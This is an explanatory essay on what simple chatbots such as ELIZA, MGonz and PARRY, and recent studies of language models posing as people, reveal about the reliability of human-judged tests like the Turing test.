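# What simple bots that fool people reveal about human-judged tests of machine ability

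## What does a person's verdict on a machine measure?

A human-judged test scores a machine by a person's opinion. The person talks to a program or reads its output, then judges whether it is human, whether it understands, or how good its work is. The English mathematician Alan Turing described the most famous test of this kind in 1950. Developers of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, still compare them partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Since the 1960s, people have also mistaken some very simple programs for humans, or confided in them as if they were human.

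If 30 percent of the people who chat with a program decide that it is human, that figure depends on the judges and the setting as well as the program. It depends on how much the judges knew and how patient they were. It also depends on whether they had five minutes or an hour, whether they were in a laboratory or on a dating site, and whether they had been warned that they might be talking to a machine. The same program could get a different figure with other judges or in another setting, but newspapers will report that it fools 30 percent of people, as if the figure were a property of the program alone.

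Simple bots are useful for studying what a person's verdict measures. They answer by matching keywords and filling in prepared replies. They have little or no memory and no model of what words mean, as anyone can confirm by reading their code. So when a judge credits a simple bot with understanding, the mistake has to come from the judge or the setting. A favourable verdict on a modern language model is much harder to interpret because nobody can yet read the model in that way.

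### Turing's game and its two forms

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from the question of whether machines can think, then replaced it with a party game. He wrote that answering the question by how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator who knows them only as X and Y sends them both written questions to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

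That question compares how often interrogators are wrong when a machine plays with how often they are wrong when a man and a woman play. Inattentive interrogators would do badly in both cases, so the machine would get less credit for mistakes caused by their inattention. Most later versions of the test leave out the round with the man and the woman, so they lack this check on the judges.

Readers also disagree about what the interrogator is supposed to decide once the machine has joined. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford pointed out that nothing in Turing's text changes the task. On a literal reading, which they call the gender test, the interrogator is still trying to find the woman, and the possibility that a player isn't human never comes up. On the usual reading, which they call the species test, the interrogator knows that a machine is playing and tries to pick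 it out.

The species test comes in two forms. In the three-party form, a judge talks to two witnesses, one human and one machine, and says which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it, which will be 50 percent if the judge cannot tell the difference. In the two-party form, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. Turing described something close to the two-party form in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, where he imagined a jury questioning a machine. He added that the jury should sometimes question a real man, so that its members could not simply answer "machine" every time.

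In a two-party test, a judge who calls four out of five witnesses human, whoever they are, gives every machine a score of 80 percent. The three-party test removes that bias because the judge has to call one of the witnesses a machine, but judges can still guess. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 30 percent for the machine. If six judges in ten toss a coin and the other four always spot the machine, it wins 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, of its games. It has then met Turing's forecast without giving anyone a reason to think it human. Credulity here means anything that makes a verdict favourable regardless of what the system can do, whether that is guessing, a bias towards "human", or a wrong idea of what machines are like.

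In 1962 Joseph Weizenbaum, then a programmer at General Electric, wrote about a program that played the board game gomoku by a simple strategy. He suggested that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool people, and that one can measure the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. Both factors describe the observers. Shrager (2024) reprints the passage in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* and takes it as a sign that Weizenbaum was less interested in programs than in how people interpret them. Weizenbaum soon moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote ELIZA, the program that made the point famous.

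### How ELIZA answers a sentence

ELIZA combines a general program for taking sentences apart with a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, makes it reply roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who turns a patient's remarks back as questions. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared the procedure to that of a foreigner with a good ear but hardly any English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks sympathetically how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days, without needing to know what "unhappy" means.

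Weizenbaum's worked example is the sentence "You are very helpful." The program scans it from left to right, looking up each word in a dictionary of keywords (about fifty in the largest script at the time), and finds "you". During the scan it also swaps the pronouns, so the text becomes "I are very helpful". The program then tries the keyword's templates in order. One requires the words "I remind you of" and doesn't match. The next requires "I are", with anything or nothing before and after, and matches. Its reply pattern is "What makes you think I am" followed by whatever came after "I are", so the typewriter prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

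The program then advances a counter so that the next sentence of the same form gets a different reply pattern ("Does it please you to believe I am..."). A user who typed "You are very glorbish" would get an equally smooth reply repeating "very glorbish".

A few refinements make the result less mechanical. Keywords are ranked, so in "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", and the reply is a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" usually have one person in mind. The script therefore contains a little psychology, as he insisted, but he put it there and the program can't use it in any other way. The program also splits the input at commas and full stops, keeps a single phrase and discards the rest.

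When the program finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or "What does that suggest to you". It also stores reworded copies of some sentences containing "my", and can print one of these instead. In the dialogue Weizenbaum published, a young woman remarks early on that her boyfriend made her come. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The reply reads as if a listener had been thinking about her earlier remark. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told his readers that this was the only reply in the dialogue connected to anything before the user's latest line, so they had supplied any other continuity they noticed.

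Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform and never just a pattern-matching therapist. That seems a fair description of Weizenbaum's engineering, and his later version could do calculations. But the people who confided in ELIZA were typing to the DOCTOR script, which fits on two journal pages.

### Three errors that go by one name

"Fooled" covers at least three different mistakes, and they do not spoil the same tests.

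Mistaking a machine for a person spoils tests in which judges decide whether something is human, namely both forms of Turing's game. It is the easiest of these mistakes to study because the organiser knows who or what was at the other end and can count how often the judges were wrong.

A person who knows that a program is producing the replies may still read comprehension or sympathy into them. This separate tendency is called the "ELIZA effect". *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's description that people read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols. The effect undermines interviews, meaning any assessment in which somebody converses with a system and then reports that it understands, reasons or feels. Turing's game doesn't prevent this, because the judge doesn't have to say whether the machine does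 any of these things. For most systems, nobody can look up whether understanding was present, though ELIZA is an exception because of those two printed pages.

People also give a machine's work, such as an essay or advice, a better mark than its content deserves, perhaps because it reads well. This makes grades and preference votes unreliable.

A person can mistake a machine for a human, credit it with understanding it lacks, or overrate its work, and each error can happen without the others. A customer may take a booking program for a human clerk yet think the clerk understands almost nothing. A teacher may know that a machine wrote an essay and doubt that it understood any of it, yet still mark the essay too high. The errors also need different remedies. Telling people that they are talking to a machine corrects the first error, but it doesn't help someone like the teacher, who already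 knew.

### Weizenbaum's secretary

Weizenbaum's secretary is the standard example of someone who already knew. In his 1967 account, she had watched him work on the program for a long time before she asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He told the story with some satisfaction, as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. By 1976 his tone was darker. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

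The story is good evidence that the ELIZA effect, if that is what it was, does not require mistaking the program for a person. It is less clear whether she credited the program with any understanding. Her employer was standing there reading what she typed, and people also shut the door to write in a diary without supposing that the diary understands them. Her request shows that she was about to type something private, but Weizenbaum inferred the belief behind it.

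According to the same 1967 paper, Weizenbaum instructed new users to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend they were really talking to one, and never step out of the role. Someone who followed these instructions would produce an intimate transcript without believing any of it. He does not record whether his secretary received them.

The details of the story also vary. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says that he asked the secretary to his office and sat her at the keyboard, but in the 1967 version the idea was hers. Berry and Ciston searched the MIT project's staff lists for her. For a time they and their colleagues considered that she might be a composite of several users, or a running joke at MIT, though they thought it clear that a secretary of Weizenbaum's had used the program. They also found that later writers had often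 merged her with the "young lady" of the published dialogue, with little evidence that the two were the same person. In August 2024 they added that they were now highly certain they knew her name and were debating how to acknowledge her. The literary scholar Rebecca Roach, who searched for her separately, wrote in March 2024 that the history of talking machines "remains one sided". The secretary's own account, if she ever gave one, has not turned up.

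Even the famous ELIZA dialogue is not an exact record. In an archive copy dated 22 March 1965, the user answers ELIZA's sympathy with "He's right. I am unhappy" and hopes to get along with her father. In the version printed in 1966, she says "It's true" instead of "He's right", and hopes to get along with her mother. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found the original code in 2021, along with many previously unseen conversations. Weizenbaum had edited many of these conversations by hand.

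Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, *ELIZA*, supports the other early claim, that people took the program for a human being, only with a passing remark that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that it was not human. It doesn't report the number of subjects, the procedure, or what the subjects had heard beforehand. Weizenbaum knew that this was not enough, and in the same passage he sketched the missing experiments. An experimenter could lead people to believe that a person in another room was typing the replies, and measure how long a script could sustain the belief. The experimenter could also degrade the program step by step to see when it stopped being credible, vary the opening instruction, or tell people outright that it was a machine and ask what they came to believe about it. These are almost the right questions, but Shrager found that Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments.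 His archive holds a signed outline of a companion paper, apparently unfinished. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did run ELIZA with their own subjects, but they were studying two-person communication, not how people interpret machines. Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist interested in how people make sense of a chatbot's turns, studied the subject in the same years but never published his results.

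So the original case of the ELIZA effect rests on anecdotes from the man who wrote the program and later based an argument on them. The anecdotes make it believable that the effect exists, but they don't show how common or strong it was. Researchers entered ELIZA in controlled Turing tests only decades later.

### The judge as the weak part of the instrument

In 1964, before ELIZA was in print, the philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied the imitation game in the journal *Mind*. In his version, the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in the wall and has to tell, from the way somebody steps on it, whether a man or a woman is on the other side. A box that drops rocks on the foot might do as well as the man, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate people. Gunderson was objecting to the inference that winning a game shows an ability. His example also shows how much a verdict depends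 on what the judge can discover, which is very little with a foot in a hole.

Hayes and Ford observed that the rules of the game don't specify what the judge should be like, yet the result depends on how clever, knowledgeable and insightful the judge is. In their example, linguists had reported that American women tend to distinguish crimson from scarlet where men say "red". A judge who knows this research can use it to unmask a man posing as a woman, so the man has to know it too. The game becomes harder every time somebody publishes a new finding, so there is no fixed standard for a player to reach.

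They also called the game an experiment designed to detect nothing, because a machine passes when the judge finds no difference between it and a person. The result alone cannot show whether there was no difference or the judge did not ask sufficiently telling questions. Psychologists teach their students to avoid such designs because a more careful test might always have found a difference.

Their most damaging evidence is how judgments of ELIZA's technique changed over time. When the program appeared, some people found its conversation quite human. At the Loebner competition, a public Turing test that began in 1991, judges identified many programs as machines at the first hint of a resemblance to ELIZA. The technique had stayed much the same, but the judges had by then met such programs. The standard also shifted against humans. Some Loebner judges rated a human participant as a machine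 because she wrote extended, well-made paragraphs full of information.

Some of these criticisms go too far. Hayes and Ford say that the game can register only complete success, but a win rate is a matter of degree and can be tracked from year to year if the judges stay comparable. The charge that the game detects nothing applies only to passes. If ordinary judges repeatedly unmask a program within a few minutes, that is a solid finding about the program. The complaint that Turing left out the judge is also mistaken, since he wrote of an "average interrogator" and, in the 1952 broadcast, wanted a jury who were not experts on machines. But this doesn't help him much, because a simple bot has the best chance of deceiving such judges.

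Others have defended Turing by denying that he meant to set an examination at all. Blay Whitby, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, notes that Turing was always careful to write of a "game" and that the word "test" came from his commentators. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, instead keeps the test as a scientific criterion, but requires the machine's performance to be truly indistinguishable from a person's, which is far harder than fooling a few people for a few minutes. In Harnad's view, if a judge is fooled, the test was stopped too early.

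Turing explained why he trusted behaviour when he replied to the objection that a machine might say all the right things and feel nothing. He said that the only way to be certain that a machine thinks would be to be that machine. The same is true of other people, since nobody has direct access to anyone else's thoughts. Rather than argue about it forever, we keep to what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He saw no principled reason to accept conversation as evidence that a neighbour thinks but reject it for a machine.

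The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, but it depends on the kind of conversation. Turing's model was the oral examination. He remarked that people already use the game, with one of the players left out, to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and he imagined an examiner pressing a candidate on the wording of a sonnet. Weizenbaum made a similar comparison. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding, as every teacher should know, is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, not whether he can keep a conversation going. When he gave his second version of ELIZA a script for geometry and asked for the area of a ball of radius 10, it had to ask whether a ball was a sphere before it printed 1256.6359. That answer is correct to two decimal places, regardless of who judges it. Weizenbaum was willing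 to say that a program that asked relevant questions and solved the problem had understood what it was told.

DOCTOR's users came to talk about themselves, not to test the program, so it did all they asked by keeping them talking. An examiner who asked about a line of Shakespeare and got back "What does that suggest to you" would soon have lost patience.

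## Are people fooled because they do not expect a machine?

People sometimes lost patience with DOCTOR without suspecting that it was a program. Early one Saturday, probably in the late 1960s, a vice president of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting company near MIT, came into the firm's computer room hoping to use the computer for a sales demonstration. He found a note on the teletype, an electric typewriter wired to the computer, with instructions to type all messages there and end each one with a period. Daniel Bobrow, who headed BBN's work on artificial intelligence, often used the computer from a teletype at home, so the vice president assumed that he would be typing to Bobrow. In fact, somebody had just got a copy of DOCTOR running and left the note.

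*A Turing Test Passed*, an undated typescript by Bobrow, records what followed. The vice president typed that he might be able to make some extra sales, and the program printed a question about why he wasn't sure. He explained that his customers had never seen the system demonstrated, and it replied with a question about whether this meant very much to him. When he typed that this was ridiculous, it printed a question about what he meant by that. Finally he typed a telephone number and told Bobrow to call him, but he forgot the period, so the program kept waiting for the end of his message and printed nothing. Infuriated by the silence, he phoned Bobrow at home, woke him up and demanded to know why he was being so snotty. Bobrow replied, "What do you mean why am I being snotty to you?", which was very nearly the form the program had been using. It took him a while to convince the man that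 it really had been the computer.

The program was probably the copy of ELIZA that Bernie Cosell, a programmer at BBN, wrote in Lisp soon after Weizenbaum's paper came out. Shrager describes Cosell writing it on the same model of computer. Only Bobrow's account survives, and it may have been embellished in retelling. If it happened roughly as he says, though, the vice president noticed that the replies were maddening and attributed them to Bobrow's bad manners. He expected a colleague and doesn't seem to have considered that he might be talking to a program.

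That suggests that people take simple bots for humans because they aren't expecting a machine. This can explain only the first of the three errors, mistaking a machine for a person. It can't explain the reaction of Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew she was typing to a program.

### An hour and a half with MGonz

The best-known case comes from Mark Humphrys, who wrote a Lisp version of ELIZA in 1987 as a student at University College Dublin. He explains in *How My Program Passed the Turing Test* (2008) that he kept the pattern matching but replaced the therapist's sympathy with insults, prying questions and an occasional compliment. If a user typed "yes", the program replied that it didn't believe the answer. It answered any sentence beginning "You are" with a retort that used the user's own words, for instance by agreeing with the description and asking whether it was a crime. It had no memory,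 not even the small store of earlier remarks that Weizenbaum had given ELIZA.

In February 1989 Humphrys put the program, now called MGonz, on BITNET, a network that connected universities around the world. BITNET users could leave an answering program running after they logged out, typically to tell callers "Back in 2 hours". Humphrys altered his to pass each incoming message to MGonz and send back its reply. Anyone who messaged him while he was away got these replies under his name, with no warning.

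On 2 May somebody at Drake University in Iowa, whom Humphrys never identified, sent him a message and kept talking for an hour and a half. The stranger noticed early on that the replies repeated themselves. He typed some of them out and asked what they were, then asked whether two people were using the account, and whether Humphrys kept "all these silly sayings on some sort of control". Eventually he settled on the theory that his correspondent typed slowly and so had a stock of phrases he could send with a single command. When an unfamiliar reply arrived, he took it as a sign that his correspondent had typed it himself ("o my he actually typed something"). He complained that his correspondent sounded like a robot that repeats everything, but carried on arguing with him.

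Luck helped MGonz a good deal. The stranger asked whether there were two people on the account, and the word "there" for some reason matched a list of sexual keywords, so MGonz asked him when he had last had sex. He said yesterday. When MGonz asked again, he insisted for a while, then admitted it had been longer. MGonz would have dropped the subject if the stranger had, but he kept coming back to boast. Later he demanded something new. The word "new" matched a list of holiday words, so MGonz replied that Paris is a beautiful city, and he remarked that this, at last, was different. The script also contained several lines about being a computer, but by chance none of them came up. The conversation ended with the stranger repeatedly abusing MGonz, which replied each time.

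Humphrys thinks this can count as passing the Turing test, depending on how one defines the rules. It would not count under Turing's own rules, because nobody had told the stranger that the other party might be a machine.

The stranger's theory was wrong but plausible, since it accounted for the repetition, the irrelevance and the rare fresh remark. Automatic replies were common on BITNET, so he may well have met some before. Humphrys had also built something close to what the stranger imagined. He could insert his own messages among the program's from a second computer, and he once used the same channel to tease a friend, who asked if he was talking to a ghost. Readers therefore have to trust that Humphrys stayed out of the Drake conversation, although the replies he prints read like the script.

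### What the warned users can tell us

Other people talked to much the same script knowing it was a program. Friends who had heard about it traded a few insults with it and got bored, and one of them broke off to congratulate Humphrys on his work. In 1998 another programmer put the script on a web page. A visitor typed three times in a row that the program was simply responding to stimuli, got three different retorts, and told it that it was defective. On a similar page, someone gathering material for a newspaper column called it a rude robot. It provoked some web users a little, but according to Humphrys, a conversation of an hour and a half doesn't happen when users know they are talking to a machine.

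The script stayed nearly the same while people's expectations differed, but the comparison is weak because nobody randomly assigned people to be warned or unwarned. The friends knew Humphrys, the web users had gone looking for a chatbot, and he guesses that the stranger came through the chat rooms he used.

The long conversation was also the exception among people who had no warning. In March and April 1989, several friends and strangers encountered MGonz unprepared and backed off immediately. Humphrys writes that he was waiting for someone who wouldn't. He kept a list of university staff whom MGonz was supposed to ignore, but a missing space in the list let one of them through, and the exchange merely baffled the staff member.

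The length of a conversation is a poor measure of whether someone was fooled. A person may stop because he knows he is typing to a program and is bored, or because he thinks a human being has just insulted him. Some of those who backed off may have been fooled as completely as the stranger from Drake, but Humphrys doesn't report asking them what they thought they had been talking to.

Humphrys attributes only part of the deception to surprise. He gives much of the credit to the bot's aggression and sexual questions, which he thinks aroused emotions that kept the stranger from noticing that he was talking to a bot. He makes this argument more strongly about Jenny18, a later bot that offered its users sex chat. He also says that privacy mattered, because nobody in a public contest would talk that way knowing that the other judges would read it. The deception may well have required surprise,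 emotion and privacy together, and an unwarned but calm person may well have caught on within minutes.

### A chatbot's words in a person's mouth

Corti and Gillespie (2015), at the London School of Economics, later ran something closer to a proper test. In *A truly human interface*, they had people talk face to face with a woman who spoke only the words of a chatbot, a hybrid they call an "echoborg". In the basic arrangement, a hidden microphone picked up what the participant said. A researcher in the next room typed it into the chatbot and read the reply into the woman's concealed earpiece, and she repeated it as she heard it. Replies took about five seconds on average. For comparison, other participants read the chatbot's replies on a screen. Every conversation lasted ten minutes, and the three experiments differed in what the participants had been told.

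The first was a three-party test with Cleverbot, a program that assembles its replies from past conversations with people on the internet. The judges knew they were comparing a machine with a person. All 21 judges who used text picked out the human. Another 20 judges typed their questions and heard the answers from two women sitting in front of them, one repeating Cleverbot's words and the other a real person's. Eighteen of these judges were right, so Cleverbot's win rate rose from zero to 10 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Its average score on a ten-point scale of how human it seemed rose from 2.1 to 4.1, even though the judges had been told that neither woman would say anything of her own.

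The second experiment gave people a reason to expect strange answers. Participants were told that the other party was either passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot, and they had to say which. The replies always came from the chatbot Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read them on a screen, 11 decided that a human was pretending. Of the 28 who heard them from the woman sitting opposite, 22 did. Clumsy replies were no longer evidence of a chatbot, because a person imitating one would be clumsy too.

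In the third experiment, nobody mentioned chatbots. The 41 participants believed they were helping with a study of how strangers talk to each other, and that their partner was another participant. The researchers used Cleverbot and two recent Loebner winners, Mitsuku and Rose. Afterwards they asked each person about the partner's personality, and then whether anything had seemed suspicious. Fourteen of the 21 people in the text group said they felt they had been talking to a computer program or a robot, compared with three of the 20 who had met the woman.

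The text group's answers count against the idea that lack of warning is enough to fool people. Two thirds of these participants suspected a machine after ten minutes, though they had no warning and no insults to distract them. The figure may be a little high, since asking people about their suspicions can prompt them to come up with some. Only seven of the 21 wrote, on a questionnaire before the interview, that the study was about interaction with computers or robots. People who volunteer for psychology experiments also tend to be more alert to tricks than a student chatting on BITNET in 1989.

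The people who met the woman also noticed that something was wrong. They rated her 2.7 out of ten for seeming human, slightly below the text group's 3.0, and felt less comfortable. But 15 of the 20 suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers. Several guessed that the experiment was about coping with odd situations, or talking to shy people or to someone with a condition such as autism. Like the stranger from Drake, they looked for a human explanation, but they had much better grounds than he did because a living person was sitting six feet away.

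Corti and Gillespie randomised the interface in each experiment, and everybody within an experiment had the same information about bots. They therefore varied expectation only indirectly, by using a human body, which makes it seem impossible that a machine is involved. A direct test would run one bot in one setting and warn a randomly chosen half of the people.

### When being fooled is reasonable

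Suppose that one correspondent in 1,000 is a bot, and that a certain reply, such as an insult repeated word for word, appears in half of all conversations with bots and 1 percent of conversations with people. A bot is then 50 times as likely as a person to produce this reply. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are with bots, and 50 of those contain the repeated insult. The other 99,900 are with people, and 999 of those contain it. Only 50 of the 1,049 conversations with the insult therefore involve a bot, which is just under 5 percent. Someone who receives the insult and assumes it came from a rude human will be right about 19 times out of 20.

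Now suppose that half of all correspondents are bots. The same reply turns up in 25,000 conversations with bots and 500 with people, so the chance of a bot is 98 percent. This is Bayes's rule, which says that the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other:

odds of a bot afterwards = odds of a bot beforehand × 50

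The odds beforehand are 1 to 999 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second. In a contest, the organiser can tell the judges the odds.

The figures are invented, but the one for 1989 surely overstates the chance that a chat partner was a bot. Humphrys thinks MGonz may have been the first program on the network to surprise people in live chat, so a stranger who put the odds of talking to a bot at one in a million would have been roughly right.

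Still, he had much more evidence than one odd reply. A second reply as telling as the first would raise the 5 percent to 71 percent, and a third would raise it above 99 percent. Even starting from odds of a million to one against a bot, he would need only four such replies to make a bot more likely than not, and he must have had dozens.

But that calculation works only if each reply is new evidence, and on his theory it wasn't. If a person is sending stored phrases at the touch of a key, then after the first repetition we should expect many more, just as we would from a bot. Further repetition therefore doesn't help distinguish the lazy human from the machine, and the choice depends on which seemed more likely at the start. To tell them apart, he needed to see whether his correspondent ever understood anything. A few of MGonz's retorts happened to fit what he had just typed, so chance misled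 him again.

Most people who were fooled did not expect a machine. It was reasonable for the stranger talking to MGonz to assume at first that it was human, but less reasonable after an hour. At one point MGonz asked if he believed in MGonz, and when he asked what that was, it replied with a line in praise of blasphemers. Even a person choosing from stored phrases would have picked one that made sense. By then the replies were hard to explain as a human's, but the stranger was too busy defending his reputation to reconsider. Humphrys's point about anger seems to apply to this later part of the conversation.

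### A default, or a good guess?

Psychologists have argued over a closely related question, why people believe lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his summary, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, that people believe others by default. Unless something triggers suspicion, "the very thought that maybe we shouldn't does not even come to mind". He thinks this default is good because most people are honest most of the time, and conversation would hardly work if listeners checked everything.

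The theory implies that experiments can make people more suspicious than they would otherwise be. When researchers ask people whether a speaker is lying, the question itself makes them consider the possibility, and even then they are right only about 54 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without such a prompt, people catch almost no lies as they happen. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as an ordinary participant, a common practice in psychology that real participants almost never suspect.

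A warning does not make people good at detecting deception either. In Levine's experiments, which go back to 1990, warned people caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same. If the same holds for bots, warned judges will identify more machines but also mistake more humans for machines.

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, thinks that people make an informed guess about whether a statement is true, rather than believing it by default. When the statement itself gives few clues, they rely on what they know about the situation. Most people tell the truth in most situations, so they guess that the statement is true. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to guess that it is false. Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers for suspicion is open-ended. If anything that makes people suspicious counts as a trigger, it is hard to see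 what result could contradict Levine's theory.

Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested the idea with an invented trivia game whose players had all denied cheating. Participants first guessed whether players were telling the truth, and feedback after every guess taught them how often certain behaviours, such as a higher-pitched voice, went with the truth. Some of these cues were informative, but one was worthless because players who showed it were telling the truth exactly half the time. The experimenters then told half of the participants that the game was so hard that most winners must have cheated, and the other half that it was easy and most winners had been honest. When judging players who showed the worthless cue, the first group answered "truth" 41 percent of the time and the second group 67 percent. The background story mattered less when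 the cue was more informative. This matches the pattern in the Bayesian example, and one of the models the researchers fitted to the data was a version of Bayes's rule.

Levine says he has never seen a lean towards "lie" in his own data, so the 41 percent is a problem for the view that the bias always runs towards belief. It doesn't contradict his main claim, which is that people believe by default when they aren't thinking about lying. Street and colleagues asked for a verdict on every trial, so everybody had lying in mind from the beginning.

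The bot stories don't settle the matter either. The vice president at BBN seems to have believed by default, as Levine describes. The stranger from Drake is harder to place, because he typed the word "robot" and still believed he was talking to a person. Levine could say that the trigger was too weak, while Street could say that the stranger considered that possibility and sensibly judged it unlikely. The two accounts differ more clearly on what should happen as bots become common. If people are making informed guesses, they should grow more suspicious, but if they believe by default, they may know that bots are everywhere and still not think of it while chatting.

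### Now that people expect bots

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, measured how readily people now suspect a machine. They put 786 people recruited online into groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion. In many groups, one or two members were language models with ordinary first names and instructions to write casually. The participants thought everybody was human. When asked afterwards whether each teammate was a human or an AI, they called 31.7 percent of the AIs and 27.6 percent of the humans "AI".

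A BITNET user in 1989 probably would not have taken more than a quarter of his human correspondents for machines. That is roughly what Street would predict, but it doesn't refute Levine, because the questionnaire offered "AI" as an answer and so supplied the trigger for suspicion. Two of the three discussion topics, a moral dilemma about self-driving cars and a film plot about artificial general intelligence, may also have contributed. It is not known how many people had suspected anything during the chat.

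The suspicion barely helped people identify machines. They were only 1.15 times as likely to judge an AI to be an AI as to judge a human to be one, so if half of the correspondents were machines, an "AI" verdict would raise the chance that a correspondent was a machine from 50 percent to about 53. People relied on quick replies, fluency and a scripted feel, which were poor guides. The text contained better clues, and a statistical model that used features such as the share of function words ("the", "of", "and") identified the AI in 95 percent of the groups with two humans and one machine.

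More specific information helps people much more in spotting a machine. In research on romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) had 22 people exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners every day for a week. The participants believed that both partners were people, but one was a language model. Some had doubts, usually because the partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them dismissed those doubts. When the model forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, an apology for being forgetful was enough to reassure them. When the researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it.

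Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, in which people reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or excused. Bayes's rule gives a kinder explanation. Before the announcement, a machine was a very unlikely explanation for a friend's lapse of memory. Afterwards, each partner had an even chance of being one, and the oddities people already remembered were enough to decide between them. The group was small and drawn from people connected to one university, and choosing between two partners is easier than judging one. Even so, the study is better evidence about expectation than MGonz, because the same people judged the same conversations before and after they learned that a machine was involved.

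One of these participants had come close to guessing during the week. Struck by how kind the answers were, the participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to write them. The stranger in 1989 had a similar theory, that a real person was using a machine to supply the phrases, and it is now very plausible to suspect anybody of this. The partner replied that he was typing in between work projects, and the participant believed him.

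## How do the setting and the bot's persona hide its limits?

Since at least 1971, programmers have given simple bots a character or setting in which a person might also miss the point or change the subject. On WhatsApp, for example, a bot can say it is typing between work projects, which is a good excuse because people really do that.

Bayes's rule shows how an excuse differs from surprise. A judge's expectations set the odds of a bot beforehand, whereas an excuse weakens the evidence that comes afterwards, and warning the judge about machines doesn't restore that evidence. The repeated insult in the earlier example turned up in half of all conversations with bots and multiplied the odds by 50. Suppose the people in question are so ill, young or facetious that 40 percent of their conversations contain something equally odd. The same reply then multiplies the odds by only 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25.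 For a judge who knows that half of the witnesses are machines, it raises the probability of a bot from 50 percent to 56 percent, compared with 98 percent for the original insult.

A setting can also prevent odd replies, either because the rules forbid awkward questions or because nobody holds a conversation with the bot at all. Many well-known cases combine such a setting with an excuse for odd replies.

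### PARRY, the paranoid patient

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University wrote a program, later called PARRY, that imitates a paranoid patient in a first interview. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, explain that the program searches each sentence for patterns classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult, or a question about the patient's sex life, raises a variable called anger. A threat, such as a mention of electric shock, raises fear, and mistrust depends on both. Friendly and neutral remarks lower all three. The program then uses these levels and the topic to pick a reply from prepared lists, so when anger is high it may print "Do you know what you are doing?"

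PARRY has more machinery than ELIZA, and its three variables give the conversation a mood. But when it recognises nothing in a sentence, it asks what the interviewer means, carries on with its own topic or starts a new one. Coming from a paranoid patient, these replies would seem like signs of distrust, though from most people they would suggest inattention.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, commenting aloud as they went. *Validation* (1973), a draft chapter about these experiments, prints some of the comments. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist called this a non sequitur, then supposed that the patient had become too defensive about the underworld to answer directly. Another asked how the patient liked the hospital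 and whether the people there got on his nerves. The replies were that he didn't communicate much with others and that he shouldn't have come. This psychiatrist described the patient as a "terse, guarded guy".

The persona didn't cover every failure. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports that three of the dozens of clinicians who tried early versions of the program diagnosed brain damage instead of paranoia. The paper traces this to the program's trouble understanding what people typed, which looked to these clinicians like a symptom.

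Colby and Hilf next mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and told them that one of each pair came from a computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 percent) picked correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists (48 percent) who answered the same question. Both results are about what guessing would give. But with only 41 psychiatrists, the 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 36 to 67 percent, so the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

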